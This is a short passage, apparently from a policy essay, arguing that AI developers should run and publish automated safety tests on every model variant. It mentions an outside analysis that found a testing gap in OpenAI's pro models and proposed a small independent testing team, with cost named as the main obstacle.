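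The page could also become boilerplate if a developer copied the same reason from one release to the next. Requiring a few automated tests on every variant would make that harder, because the developer would have to publish new scores each time. Developers are also much better placed than outsiders to run these tests. The analysis that found the gap in OpenAI's pro models proposed a team of one to three people to test new releases independently, but named cost as the main obstacle.
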